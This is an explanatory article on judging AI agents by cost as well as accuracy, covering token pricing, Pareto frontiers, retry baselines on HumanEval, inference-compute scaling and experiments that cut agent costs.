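# Should AI Agent Evaluations Report and Optimize Cost Together with Accuracy?

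## What does it mean to judge an agent on cost and accuracy together?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps on a task, such as searching a code repository, editing a file, running the tests, reading the error and trying again. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way to check each result. The main number they report is usually accuracy, the share of tasks an agent completes, which doesn't measure how much the agent cost to run. The call for evaluators to look at both goes back to *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024).

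### Model, scaffold and agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It keeps no memory between calls and cannot run programs. To use a tool, it writes a request that other software must carry out. In *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), the model-hosting company Hugging Face divides that software into a scaffold and a harness. The scaffold consists of the instructions, the tool descriptions and the rules for what the model sees at each step. The harness is the program that calls the model, executes its tool requests and decides when to stop. Many people use either word for both parts together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, uses "scaffold" in this broad sense in *why benchmarking is hard*, to mean the software that operates the agent. The broad sense is more useful for questions of cost. A run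 is one attempt by an agent at one task.

Kapoor and colleagues treat the difference between a model and an agent as a matter of degree. They consider a system more agentic when its environment is more complex, when it needs less supervision, and when the model decides the next step instead of a fixed program. The last factor affects cost the most, because nobody knows beforehand how many steps the model will take.

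The scaffold affects both accuracy and cost. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, Epoch AI reports that switching only the scaffold changes accuracy by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The effect on spending can be far larger. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports tests of two models on 50 command-line tasks in three scaffolds. Tokens per solved task differed by as much as 40 times, while pass rates for the same model stayed within eight percentage points of each other, and most of those differences were too small to distinguish from chance. A cost or accuracy figure therefore applies to a model in a particular scaffold with particular settings, such as those for retries, rather than to the model alone.

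### Tokens and what they cost

A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, and the unit in which providers price its use. OpenAI estimates in *Understanding and counting tokens* that an English token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Providers charge separately for input tokens, which are everything sent to the model, and output tokens, which are everything it generates. Output tokens usually cost several times more. They include the hidden reasoning that many models produce before they answer, so even a one-line reply can be expensive. Providers charge a third, much lower rate for cached input, which is text they processed in an earlier call and can reuse.

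These are list prices per million tokens from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* in late 2026. The last column shows the price of a single agent run of 3.7 million tokens, 98% of them cached.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | One run of 3.7M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $1.30 to $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 | $4.40 to $7.30 |
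| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.04 to $0.07 |

The ranges come from pricing the uncached 2% first as all input and then as all output. Without caching, the run on Fable would cost about $30. Astra's input and output prices are a quarter higher than Fable's, but the same run costs two to three times as much on Astra because its cached rate is five times higher. In practice, no two models would use the same number of tokens. OpenAI warns that a lower price per token may not mean a lower total, since models split text differently and generate different amounts of reasoning. Tools can also add fees. OpenAI charges $10 per thousand web searches, plus the cost of the input tokens from the search results.

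### Why one run uses so many tokens

A chatbot exchange is short, usually a few hundred tokens or perhaps a thousand. In the *ThoughtTrace* (2026) conversations, the median user message was 13 tokens long and a typical answer was about 561. Answers in *ShareChat* (2025), which covers five chatbot platforms, averaged 1,115 tokens, compared with 520 in the older WildChat collection.

An agent run is larger by orders of magnitude, mostly because the model processes the same text repeatedly. The agent's own writing accounts for little of the difference. Model providers' interfaces typically keep no record between calls, as *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) explains, so the software has to resend the relevant history each time. Every file the agent opens and every error message it receives is added to that history, and the model processes all of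 it at the next step.

Suppose the instructions, tool descriptions and task take up *s* tokens, and each step adds *d* more. The first call sends *s* tokens, the second *s* + *d*, the third *s* + 2*d*. Over *n* calls the input comes to

*ns* + *d* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

With *s* = 10,000 and *d* = 1,000, a run of 20 calls sends 390,000 tokens and a run of 50 calls sends 1.7 million, even though the conversation never exceeds about 60,000 tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls, which quickly makes long runs expensive.

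Measurements fit this picture. Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPlan*, ran Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 on issues from a benchmark called SWE-bench Pro. It used 3.7 million tokens per issue on average, and 98% of those were cache reads, the same text going past the model again. In one case the agent had found the right file by its second call. It then made 27 more calls exploring tests before its first edit and 21 after it to check the patch, 50 calls and 2.7 million tokens altogether. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, compared kinds of coding work and found that agent tasks take about 1,200 times the tokens of a multi-round chat and 3,500 times those of a single-round reasoning problem. (They call the growth in input exponential; with steps of equal size it is quadratic, which is bad enough.)

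An agent's cost also varies between runs of the same task. Bai and colleagues ran each agent four times on the same problems. The most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Any single cost figure for an agent is therefore an average over runs.

### The Pareto frontier

Ranking agents is harder when each is measured on both cost and accuracy. For example, four imaginary agents might each attempt the same 100 tasks once.

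| Agent | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | $20 | $0.29 |
| B | 72 | $200 | $2.78 |
| C | 65 | $40 | $0.62 |
| D | 50 | $5 | $0.10 |

A solves five more tasks than C for half the money, so someone who cares only about accuracy and cost has no reason to pick C. A is said to dominate C, meaning that it is at least as accurate and at least as cheap, and better on at least one of the two. The Pareto frontier is the set of agents that no other agent dominates, which here are D, A and B. D is on the frontier because no agent is cheaper, and B is on it because no agent is more accurate, even though B costs ten times as much as A for two more solved tasks.

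The frontier discards bad options without choosing among the good ones. That takes a view of what a solved task is worth. Going from D to A buys 20 more solutions for $15, or 75 cents each. Going from A to B buys two more for $180, or $90 each. A buyer who values a solution at $5 should take A, and B makes sense only above $90. (A buyer can also land between two agents by sending each task to one or the other at random.)

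B's place on the frontier is also uncertain because the test has only 100 tasks. Chance can easily move a 70% score by four or five points on a test that size, so B's two-point lead might disappear in a rerun. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises against calling one configuration more accurate or cheaper than another unless the claim holds after accounting for uncertainty in the comparison. If B's true accuracy is no higher than A's, then A dominates B because it costs $180 less.

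Combining cost and accuracy into a single ratio, such as solved tasks per dollar, can be misleading. D has by far the highest ratio, at ten solved tasks per dollar, but it fails half the time. Jarmak objects to such ratios because they can favour a cheap configuration whose accuracy is below the minimum anyone would accept, and because they hide how much accuracy the extra spending brings at the expensive end.

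### Expected cost per success

There is one situation in which a ratio is the right number, and that is when a user can keep trying until something works. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the expected cost of a correct solution as

expected cost per success = cost of one run ÷ probability that a run succeeds.

If each run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, it takes 1/*p* runs on average to get one success. An agent that costs $1 a run and succeeds 5% of the time needs 20 runs on average, so a success costs $20 on average. But there is a 36% chance that the first 20 runs all fail, and a user who wants to be 90% sure of a solution has to budget for 45 runs.

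The formula holds only if retries are independent and someone or something can recognise a success. Jarmak points out that real attempts are correlated. An agent that misreads a task once may well misread it the same way again, in which case extra runs produce fewer successes than the formula predicts. In ordinary use, a test suite or a compiler can recognise a success, but users don't have a benchmark's hidden answer key. Where a person must check each attempt, the cost of a run should include the checking. Adding a $5 review to the $1 run above raises the cost per success to $120.

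Erol and colleagues define the measure for a single problem, which matters because an average success rate can hide differences between tasks. D's 50% could mean an even chance on every task, in which case retrying would eventually solve all 100 at an expected cost of ten cents each. Or it could mean certain success on half the tasks and none on the rest. On the tasks D never solves, a retry loop would spend money until somebody stopped it, so the expected cost is infinite.

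Failed runs also count in the numerator, and they tend to be the more expensive ones. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that all eight failed than on the 230 that all eight solved. They suggest that one likely reason is that the models can't reliably detect when a task is beyond their ability.

### Reporting, controlling and optimizing cost

People who argue about cost and agents are often arguing about three different demands.

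Under cost reporting, evaluators publish what a result cost alongside its score, such as 72% accuracy for $200. They can still decide how much to spend, and they don't have to prefer the cheaper agent.

Cost control requires evaluators to compare agents at matched cost, or on a plot that shows cost. Before crediting B's design with its two extra points, an evaluator would let A spend $200 as well, perhaps on ten attempts per task, and measure its accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues want this even from researchers who do not care about money, because otherwise nobody can tell whether an agent scored higher because of a better design or because it made more attempts.

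Joint optimization means that the people who build an agent try to make it both accurate and cheap, for instance by shortening A's prompts until it solves the same 70 tasks for $12.

Someone can accept the first demand, that evaluations report cost, without accepting the third, that agents be optimized for cost and accuracy together. A laboratory that wants to know the most a model can do may spend without limit and still report what it spent. Jarmak calls such a test a capability probe and considers it legitimate research, provided the result makes clear which decision the experiment was meant to support. Similarly, a scientist studying whether planning helps agents may insist on equal budgets without minding how large they are. But nobody can match or minimize a cost without measuring it first. Even a successful argument against joint optimization may therefore not count against reporting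 cost.

Critics mainly object that prices change too fast for a dollar figure to mean much, that safety evaluators should look for the most a model can do regardless of cost, and that agents tuned to be cheap may mislead people about what is possible.

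## Why can accuracy alone mislead?

Agents and models tend to score higher when evaluators spend more on running them, and an accuracy figure alone doesn't show how much was spent. Kapoor and colleagues argue in a 2024 paper, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, that a leaderboard without costs rewards extra attempts and lets people mistake them for better design. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on reasoning models, argues that a model has no single score to report if it can think for a short or a long time.

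### How repeated attempts raise a score

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so asking again sometimes turns a failure into a success. If one attempt solves a problem with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one correct answer. If it solves a problem once in ten thousand tries, 1,000 attempts give about a 10% chance, and a million make a correct answer practically certain. Benchmarks contain problems of both kinds, so the score keeps rising with more attempts, although the model stays the same.

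Kapoor and colleagues use the example of AlphaCode, a 2022 system for programming contests. Its accuracy was close to 0% with one try, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. An answer counted as correct if any of the system's ten best candidates was correct. The last doubling in accuracy took a thousand times as many attempts. A leaderboard that shows only accuracy would rank the million-attempt version first, and anyone with enough money could raise their rank by paying for more attempts. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that there is "seemingly no limit" to the amount of computing that can raise accuracy.

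That is too strong as a general statement, because a correct answer among a million is useful only if something can pick it out. Programming contests come with example tests, so a program can check each candidate automatically. Many other tasks have no such check, and the usual substitute is to generate many answers and take the most common one. *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), a set of slides for a Stanford course, reports that this method raised the language model Minerva's score on a mathematics benchmark from 33.6% to 50.3%. The gains flattened out before 100 samples. More samples only make it more certain which answer the model gives most often, so if that answer is wrong, further spending won't fix it.

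METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, quotes a similar result from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). The share of problems with at least one correct sample kept rising as the number of samples grew by four orders of magnitude. Where no automatic check existed, the gains from voting and from scoring by a second model both levelled off after several hundred samples. The worry about spending more on retries to raise accuracy therefore applies most to tasks like programming, where answers are easy to check and many agent developers compete.

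### The HumanEval experiment

Kapoor and colleagues tested whether retries could explain the success of published coding agents. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each problem describes a function to write and gives a few example tests, and a separate set of evaluation tests decides whether the answer counts. (Three of the original problems lacked example tests, so they used a version that another team had completed.)

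In April 2024 they picked three agents with high reported accuracy and public code. All three run the code the model writes and react when it fails a test. LDB passes the failing program to a debugging model, which may differ from the one that wrote it, for up to ten rounds. LATS searches a tree of alternative solutions. Reflexion has the model write down why its attempt failed before it tries again. They left out AgentCoder, the top agent on the leaderboard at the time, because it had no public code.

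Against these they set three much simpler baselines, along with single calls to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Retry prompts GPT-4 for a solution, runs the example tests, and prompts it again if any test fails, up to five attempts in all. The model gets no feedback between attempts. The temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's output, stays at zero, but the output still varies slightly between calls, so retrying can help.

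Warming does the same but raises the temperature from 0 on the first attempt to 0.3 on the next two and 0.5 on the last two. The later attempts differ more from the first, so they are less likely to repeat its mistake.

Escalation starts with a small, cheap model, Llama-3 8B, and moves to a more expensive one only when the example tests fail, first to GPT-3.5, then to Llama-3 70B and finally to GPT-4.

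Kapoor and colleagues ran every agent five times on all 164 problems. These are the average results, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets. The cost is for one pass through all the problems.

| Agent | Model | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATS | GPT-4 | 88.0% (82.3–91.5) | $134.50 |
| LDB | GPT-4 writes and debugs | 93.3% (92.1–94.5) | $6.36 |
| LDB | GPT-4 writes, GPT-3.5 debugs | 91.0% (89.0–92.1) | $2.19 |
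| LDB | GPT-3.5 writes and debugs | 80.2% (78.7–82.9) | $0.63 |
| Reflexion | GPT-4 | 87.8% (86.0–90.9) | $3.90 |
| Warming | GPT-4 | 93.2% (92.1–93.9) | $2.45 |
| Retry | GPT-4 | 92.0% (91.4–92.7) | $2.51 |
| Escalation | four models in turn | 85.0% (84.1–85.4) | $0.27 |
| Single call | GPT-4 | 89.6% (87.8–90.9) | $1.93 |
| Single call | GPT-3.5 | 73.9% (72.0–76.2) | $0.05 |

The most accurate agent, LDB with GPT-4 in both roles, beat warming by a tenth of a percentage point, or less than one problem, and cost 2.6 times as much. Reflexion cost 59% more than warming and LATS cost 55 times as much, yet both were slightly less accurate on average than a single GPT-4 call. Nearly all of the money was spent on GPT-4 calls, so these cost ratios should hold even if GPT-4's price changes.

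Warming retries only the problems that fail. Most pass on the first attempt, so it cost only 27% more than single calls, whereas five attempts at every problem would cost about five times as much. For the extra 52 cents, warming solved about six more problems.

Kapoor and colleagues say that LDB costs over 50% more than warming. This is true of three of the five versions they ran, including two that start from code written by Reflexion. The version that writes with GPT-4 and debugs with GPT-3.5 was slightly cheaper than warming and about two points less accurate, so debugging may not always waste money. The experiment does show that nobody had a good reason to credit debugging with the top scores, because Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared its agent with retry, warming or escalation on HumanEval.

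A single GPT-4 call solves about 147 of the 164 problems, so more elaborate methods can improve on it only in the remaining 17 or so. The five runs give a fair idea of how much each agent varies on these problems. They are a weaker guide to how it would do on a different 164, where chance alone could shift a 93% score by about two points. Finding no significant difference in accuracy between warming and LDB doesn't rule out a small real advantage for either, but the cost differences are far larger than the noise.

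GPT-4 might also have seen HumanEval problems in training, which would raise the scores of single calls and leave little for an agent's design to add. Kapoor and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the June 2023 versions of the OpenAI models, which had less opportunity to be trained on the problems. The pattern was the same: warming reached 90.6% for $3.88, the best LDB version 91.2% for $9.31, and LATS 83.5% for $360. This check reduces the concern but doesn't remove it, because HumanEval had been public since 2021.

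### Why designers need to control for cost

These results are useful to people on a budget, but they also show why Kapoor and colleagues want even researchers who care only about new designs to control for cost.

Suppose a researcher adds a reflection step to an agent and accuracy rises from 90% to 93%. The step might have helped the model identify its mistakes, or the gain might have come just from making extra calls. To find out, the researcher has to give the old design the same number of extra calls and compare the two designs' accuracy.

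Reporting the cost beside each score would not have been enough here. Without the three baselines, the table above would show GPT-4 at 89.6% for $1.93 and LDB at 93.3% for $6.36. Both would be on the Pareto frontier, and debugging would look like an expensive but real improvement. Only the warming result shows that plain repetition achieves the same gain for an extra 52 cents. A cost-controlled comparison therefore needs both a cost axis and a simple baseline with the same budget.

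Kapoor and colleagues also call retrying a "scientifically meaningless" way of raising accuracy. That claim is harder to defend, because a programmer who has a test suite can also use retries to get working code. For that user, warming is a good agent. It would be a mistake, though, to attribute its gains to planning or reflection, or to expect the same gains on work that has no tests.

Even on HumanEval, code that passes the example tests can still be wrong. Escalation scored below a single GPT-4 call because the cheaper models sometimes wrote code that passed the example tests but failed the evaluation tests. The method stopped as soon as a solution passed the example tests, so it never ran GPT-4 on those problems.

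### Harder tasks

Kapoor and colleagues grant that planning, reflection and debugging may help on harder programming tasks, such as those in SWE-bench, which consists of real software issues. A test can show within a second whether a short function works, but in a large repository an agent has to find the fault before it can fix it, and one that retries blindly five times may look in the wrong place each time.

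*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five difficult benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. All the models used the same simple scaffold and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition, a model learned whether each submission was correct, while in the other it learned only that its answer had been saved and had to judge whether to continue.

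Repeated submission raised scores on every benchmark. The effect that Kapoor and colleagues identified on easy problems therefore also holds on hard ones, and an evaluator who allows more submissions will still report a higher score. Feedback about correctness mattered most on SWE-Bench Pro, which is similar to SWE-bench but harder, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

The form of the extra attempts also mattered. Starting several separate runs worked best on the two question-and-answer benchmarks and worst where the agent builds on its earlier work in a persistent environment, such as a code repository. Blind retries, the method behind the HumanEval baselines, are therefore less competitive on repository work than they were on short functions.

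McFadyen and colleagues kept the scaffold fixed, so they did not test whether a more elaborate design beats a simple one at equal cost. The scaffold comparisons described earlier don't settle this either, since switching scaffolds changed accuracy noticeably on SWE-bench Verified but little on command-line tasks. Design probably matters more on hard tasks than it did on HumanEval, but we won't know how much of any particular gain comes from the design until someone gives a simpler agent the same budget.

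### Thinking time as part of the score

The second criticism applies even without an elaborate agent, when the model gives only one answer. A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it replies, and developers can usually set how much it reasons. More reasoning costs more and tends to produce better answers on difficult problems, so the score depends on a setting the evaluator chose.

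Brown argued against reporting a single score per benchmark in a May 2026 interview, which The Transcript Desk published in edited form as *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*. Brown dates the problem to the discovery that a model does better when prompted to reason step by step, which meant the same model had at least two scores. Reasoning models made the problem much worse. Companies still announce a single figure per benchmark because people expect it, a practice Brown finds "kind of silly". Brown prefers a curve with the score on one axis and compute, cost or time on the other.

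The range of possible thinking times has grown very quickly. According to Brown's slides, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and the model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours. Agents built on later models can run for days or weeks. Brown adds in the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, that scaffolds and groups of cooperating agents raise performance further, and that single numbers hide trends relevant to both safety and ability.

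o1 and o3 themselves provide an early example of the confusion. When OpenAI's results for o3 on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI came out, they ran from 76% to 88%, against at most 32% for o1. Many people took this as a leap in ability. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that nobody had tested the two models at the same cost. The o3 results lay much further to the right on the cost axis, and because the axis was logarithmic, the distance looked smaller than it was. Some of the 44-point gap may be due to a better model and some to a bigger budget, and the chart can't divide it between them.

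Kapoor and colleagues recommend nearly the same kind of plot as Brown, but they view extra computing differently. In their HumanEval argument, they treat it as a nuisance that obscures whether a design works. Brown considers it one of the main sources of a model's ability, and thinks an evaluation that leaves it out misses much of what the model can do.

Two reasoning models with the same training budget can also get different scores because one used more computing to answer. This complicates a distinction in the 2024 paper, where Kapoor and colleagues thought that researchers comparing models, as opposed to customers choosing a product, could control for the computing used in training.

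### GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5

Brown's slides use GPT-5.5 as an example, and OpenAI's published results show the problem with reporting one figure per model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.4, both at a very high reasoning setting called "xhigh". OpenAI also sells a Pro version of each model for users who want higher accuracy. GPT-5.5 Pro costs six times as much per token as GPT-5.5.

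| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | 57.7% | 58.6% | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 75.1% | 82.7% | – | – |
| CyberGym (cybersecurity) | 79.0% | 81.8% | – | – |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 82.7% | 84.4% | 89.3% | 90.1% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | 27.1% | 35.4% | 38.0% | 39.6% |

At this setting, GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.4 by only 0.9 points on SWE-Bench Pro, but OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.5 used fewer tokens. If GPT-5.4 were limited to the same number of tokens, it would have to stop earlier. Unless stopping early improved its answers, it would score 57.7% or less, and GPT-5.5's lead would be at least 0.9 points and probably larger.

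How much larger GPT-5.5's lead would be at equal token budgets depends on how steeply GPT-5.4's score rises with tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-5.4 used twice as many tokens as GPT-5.5 and that the last doubling raised its score by five points. At GPT-5.5's budget, GPT-5.4 would score 52.7%, and the lead would be 5.9 points. The models would then look nearly equal when compared on accuracy alone but clearly different at equal budgets, even though both comparisons would be correct.

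A third way to compare the models is to spend the same amount of money on each. GPT-5.5 costs more per token, so the same sum buys more tokens from GPT-5.4. The older model would then regain some of what it lost when both had the same token budget.

The Pro columns show that an older generation can outscore a newer one. GPT-5.4 Pro beats the standard GPT-5.5 on BrowseComp and FrontierMath Tier 4, although it scores lower on GDPval, a test of professional work (82.0% against 84.9%). On BrowseComp, moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 adds 1.7 points, while moving from GPT-5.4 to its Pro version adds 6.6. Which generation is better at web research therefore depends on which version the user pays for.

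### When one number is enough

Brown's argument is weaker where extra computing stops helping early. According to METR, one score taken at a reasonable budget describes the agent well enough for most purposes if the curve of score against spending flattens at a low level, but if the curve is still rising, the score depends on how much the evaluator spent.

How much a single accuracy score leaves out depends on the benchmark. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where most of McFadyen's co-authors work, reports in *More compute, more capability* that every model plateaued within the usual budget on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, so the conventional single score loses little there. On two software benchmarks, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased performance by about 25%. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work,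 for instance by running code, and little where feedback is weak.

Evaluations often limit models to far fewer tokens than they can use. McFadyen and colleagues put the typical published budget at 64,000 tokens per question for Humanity's Last Exam and 1 million for FrontierMath. They allowed 5 million and 10 million respectively, and scores on both kept improving well past the typical budgets. Newer models generally did better at the large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. An evaluator who keeps an old limit may therefore miss part of the improvement from one generation to the next.

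These curves warrant some care because the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. Some of the gains also come from runs in which the model was told whether each answer was right and could keep guessing, and users rarely have such feedback outside programming. McFadyen and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which at least prevents a model from trying each option in turn.

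A curve can also rise simply because bigger tasks take more work, for people and for agents, as Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains. If an evaluator stops an agent halfway through a long task and later lets it finish, the score goes up even though the task was already within the agent's ability. AISI's measurements partly fit this explanation. In software and cybersecurity, the longer a task takes a skilled person, the more tokens an agent needs, even in the successful run that uses the fewest.

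The two causes need different remedies. If low limits merely interrupt agents, evaluators can raise the limit until the runs finish and report a single score at that limit. If longer thinking turns wrong answers into right ones, the choice of limit always affects the result, so evaluators need to report scores at several limits.

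## Can agents be designed to be both cheap and accurate?

Several research teams have cut the cost of running an agent by a quarter to a half with little or no measured loss of accuracy. Much of the saving came from leaving out what the agent didn't need, such as extra examples in the prompt or further work on a task it had already solved. A saving found on one benchmark may not hold for other tasks, models or scaffolds.

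### How joint optimization works

Joint optimization is a search over possible designs, which a developer can carry out in four steps.

1. Choose the settings to vary, such as the model, the prompt, the tools, the step limit or the rule for stopping.
2. Run each candidate design on a set of tasks and record its accuracy and cost.
3. Keep only the candidates on the Pareto frontier.
4. Pick one design from the frontier by a rule stated in advance, for example the highest accuracy, the lowest cost above some minimum accuracy, or the lowest expected cost per success.

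The developer should then test the chosen design on new tasks, because the best of many candidates usually scored well partly through luck on the tasks used to select it.

Designers can try many settings to make an agent both cheap and accurate. In their survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) sort the waste in agent runs into five areas: unneeded context, poor tool use, excessive retries and checks, models stronger than a step requires, and unnecessary messages between cooperating agents.

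The search also costs money. Kapoor and colleagues call this the fixed cost, as opposed to the variable cost of running the agent. A search that costs $3 and saves 0.2 cents per task pays for itself after 1,500 tasks.

### The HotPotQA experiment

Kapoor and colleagues tried the procedure in 2024 on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Their agent wrote a search query, read the results, wrote a second query and then answered. They counted a question as solved if the agent retrieved all the right documents, so the scores measure retrieval, not the accuracy of the final answers.

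The agent was built in DSPy, a framework that improves prompts automatically. DSPy runs the agent on training questions, saves the successful runs, and adds up to eight of them to each prompt as examples to imitate (few-shot examples). These examples raise accuracy, but they also raise the cost because the agent has to send them with every call.

The joint optimization used 100 training questions, half to supply candidate examples and half to compare designs. A search program called Optuna then ran 16 trials to find designs with high accuracy and few added tokens. The trials varied the temperature of each part of the agent, the number and choice of examples, and whether the prompt included formatting instructions. From the undominated designs, Kapoor and colleagues picked the one with the highest accuracy on the comparison questions.

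They tested it on 200 new questions against four alternatives: a plain prompt, a prompt with formatting instructions, DSPy's standard few-shot method, and a DSPy random search for the most accurate set of examples. The results are averages over five runs, with costs per 100 questions.

| Design | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-3.5 cost | GPT-3.5 search cost | Llama-3-70B accuracy | Llama-3-70B cost | Llama-3-70B search cost |
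|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 43.6% | $0.10 | – | 44.8% | $0.19 | – |
| Formatting instructions | 37.7% | $0.07 | – | 52.7% | $0.11 | – |
| DSPy few-shot | 47.0% | $0.38 | $0.03 | 62.2% | $0.66 | $0.03 |
| DSPy random search | 49.5% | $0.38 | $2.70 | 61.7% | $0.64 | $4.82 |
| Joint optimization | 50.9% | $0.17 | $2.71 | 60.1% | $0.37 | $3.84 |

Compared with either DSPy method, joint optimization lowered the cost per question by at least 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama-3-70B. Accuracy was slightly higher with GPT-3.5 and about two points lower with Llama. On 200 questions, chance could easily produce accuracy differences of that size. The published error bars also leave out variation between searches, and a second search might have found a better or worse design.

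DSPy's few-shot method costs almost nothing to set up, so joint optimization became cheaper overall only after about 1,275 questions with GPT-3.5 and 1,332 with Llama. (The main text of the 2024 paper gives 1,350 for both.) Random search is a closer comparison because it also has an upfront search cost. Joint optimization became cheaper than random search within about ten questions on GPT-3.5 and was cheaper from the start on Llama. A developer who was going to tune the agent anyway would therefore have paid almost nothing extra to optimize for cost as well.

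The savings were probably easy to find, because DSPy fills its prompts with examples without regard to cost. An agent already trimmed by hand would have less to remove. Kapoor and colleagues call their results a starting point and expect more complex searches to do much better.

### Efficient Agents

A year later, *Efficient Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) applied the idea to GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant questions that often require web browsing. The team started from a default agent running GPT-4.1 and changed one component at a time, testing each change on the 165 public questions.

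Some extra spending bought very little. Raising the step limit from four to eight increased accuracy from 42% to 53%, but raising it again to twelve solved one more question for 42% more tokens. Generating four possible actions at each step and choosing the best also solved just one more question, for a third more tokens. Other changes improved accuracy and cost together. When the agent kept only its past actions and observations in memory, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 56.4% and token use fell by a fifth. Searching five web sources instead of two raised accuracy to 59.4%, again with fewer tokens. (Token counts are the safer guide here, since the paper lists the default agent at both $0.52 and $0.71 per question for the same number of tokens.)

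For each component of the final agent, the team chose the setting with the lowest cost per success, unless that setting substantially reduced accuracy. The agent solved 85 of the 165 questions, about 97% as many as OWL, a leading open-source agent that solved 88. It cost $0.285 per question, compared with $0.398 for OWL, and its expected cost per success was $0.55, compared with $0.75. The abstract's figure of $0.228 for the new agent covers only the easiest questions.

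The combined agent scored 51.5%, well below the scores with the memory change or the extra search sources alone. Either the settings interfere with each other, or some of the earlier gains were luck, since chance can shift a score on 165 questions by about four points. Testing components one at a time can't distinguish these explanations. The team also chose the settings using the same questions as the final evaluation, so there was no test on new ones. OWL's published score on GAIA was 69.7%, so the comparison used a version of OWL that performed far below its best.

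### Searching over whole designs

Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, varied the parts of an agent together, which avoided the problem of changing them one at a time. For each part, the search could choose among six models and among methods such as a single model call, an agent loop or ordinary code. An evolutionary algorithm started with 12 configurations and recombined the better ones over five generations. They ran searches like this on most of ten benchmarks and tried every configuration on the two with few options.

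On a set of puzzles about where people believe objects are, the search found a workflow that scored 86% on 50 validation cases with one model. With another model, it scored 84% at about a seventh of the cost. Both versions scored 78% on 50 new cases, so the more expensive one had no measured advantage in accuracy there.

Kumar and colleagues also compared fixed workflows, in which a person decides the sequence of steps in advance, with agent loops that had the same tools. Across 19 benchmarks, the fixed workflows averaged 64% accuracy at $0.70 per 100 tasks, while the loops averaged 56% at $1.66. But the loops were more accurate on seven of the benchmarks, and the workflow figure excludes the fixed cost of the roughly six weeks people spent building and tuning the workflows. Much of the work people want agents for doesn't suit a fixed workflow, because its steps aren't known in advance.

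Better search methods support some of the optimism in the 2024 paper. In *Agentic AutoRAG* (2026), an AI agent chose which designs to try for a system that answers questions from healthcare documents. Its best design reached 77% accuracy at $0.00074 per query, compared with 71.5% at $0.00128 for the best conventional search. The search method in *MoFlow* (Lu, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) returns workflows for many different trade-offs, so a user can change priorities without searching again.

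A search can find good agent designs without testing every option, though it may miss many other good ones. In *Which Model for Which Role?*, Xie, He and colleagues (2026) built a search method around the fact that model assignments that are cheap to run are also cheap to evaluate. On HotPotQA, they had full results for all 100 ways of assigning ten models to two roles. For a tenth of the cost of testing all 100, their method found 58% of the Pareto frontier on average, and 97% of the assignments it recommended were on the frontier.

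### Using cheaper models for some steps

An agent can also save money by reserving its most expensive model for difficult steps. *AgentRouter* (2026) describes a small classifier that picks one of four models, from GPT-4o down to Llama-3-8B, for each step. *TurnCost* (2026), a study of coding agents' costs, reports that the classifier cut costs by 71.8% and kept 97.3% of the strongest model's quality.

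The test runs for AgentRouter had only 4 to 12 steps. *TurnCost* points out that coding runs are much longer and that switching models loses the discount for cached text. At the list prices given earlier, Claude Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much as GPT-6 Luna for new input. But rereading a 50,000-token transcript from Fable's cache costs one cent, only twice the half cent it costs to send the transcript to Luna for the first time.

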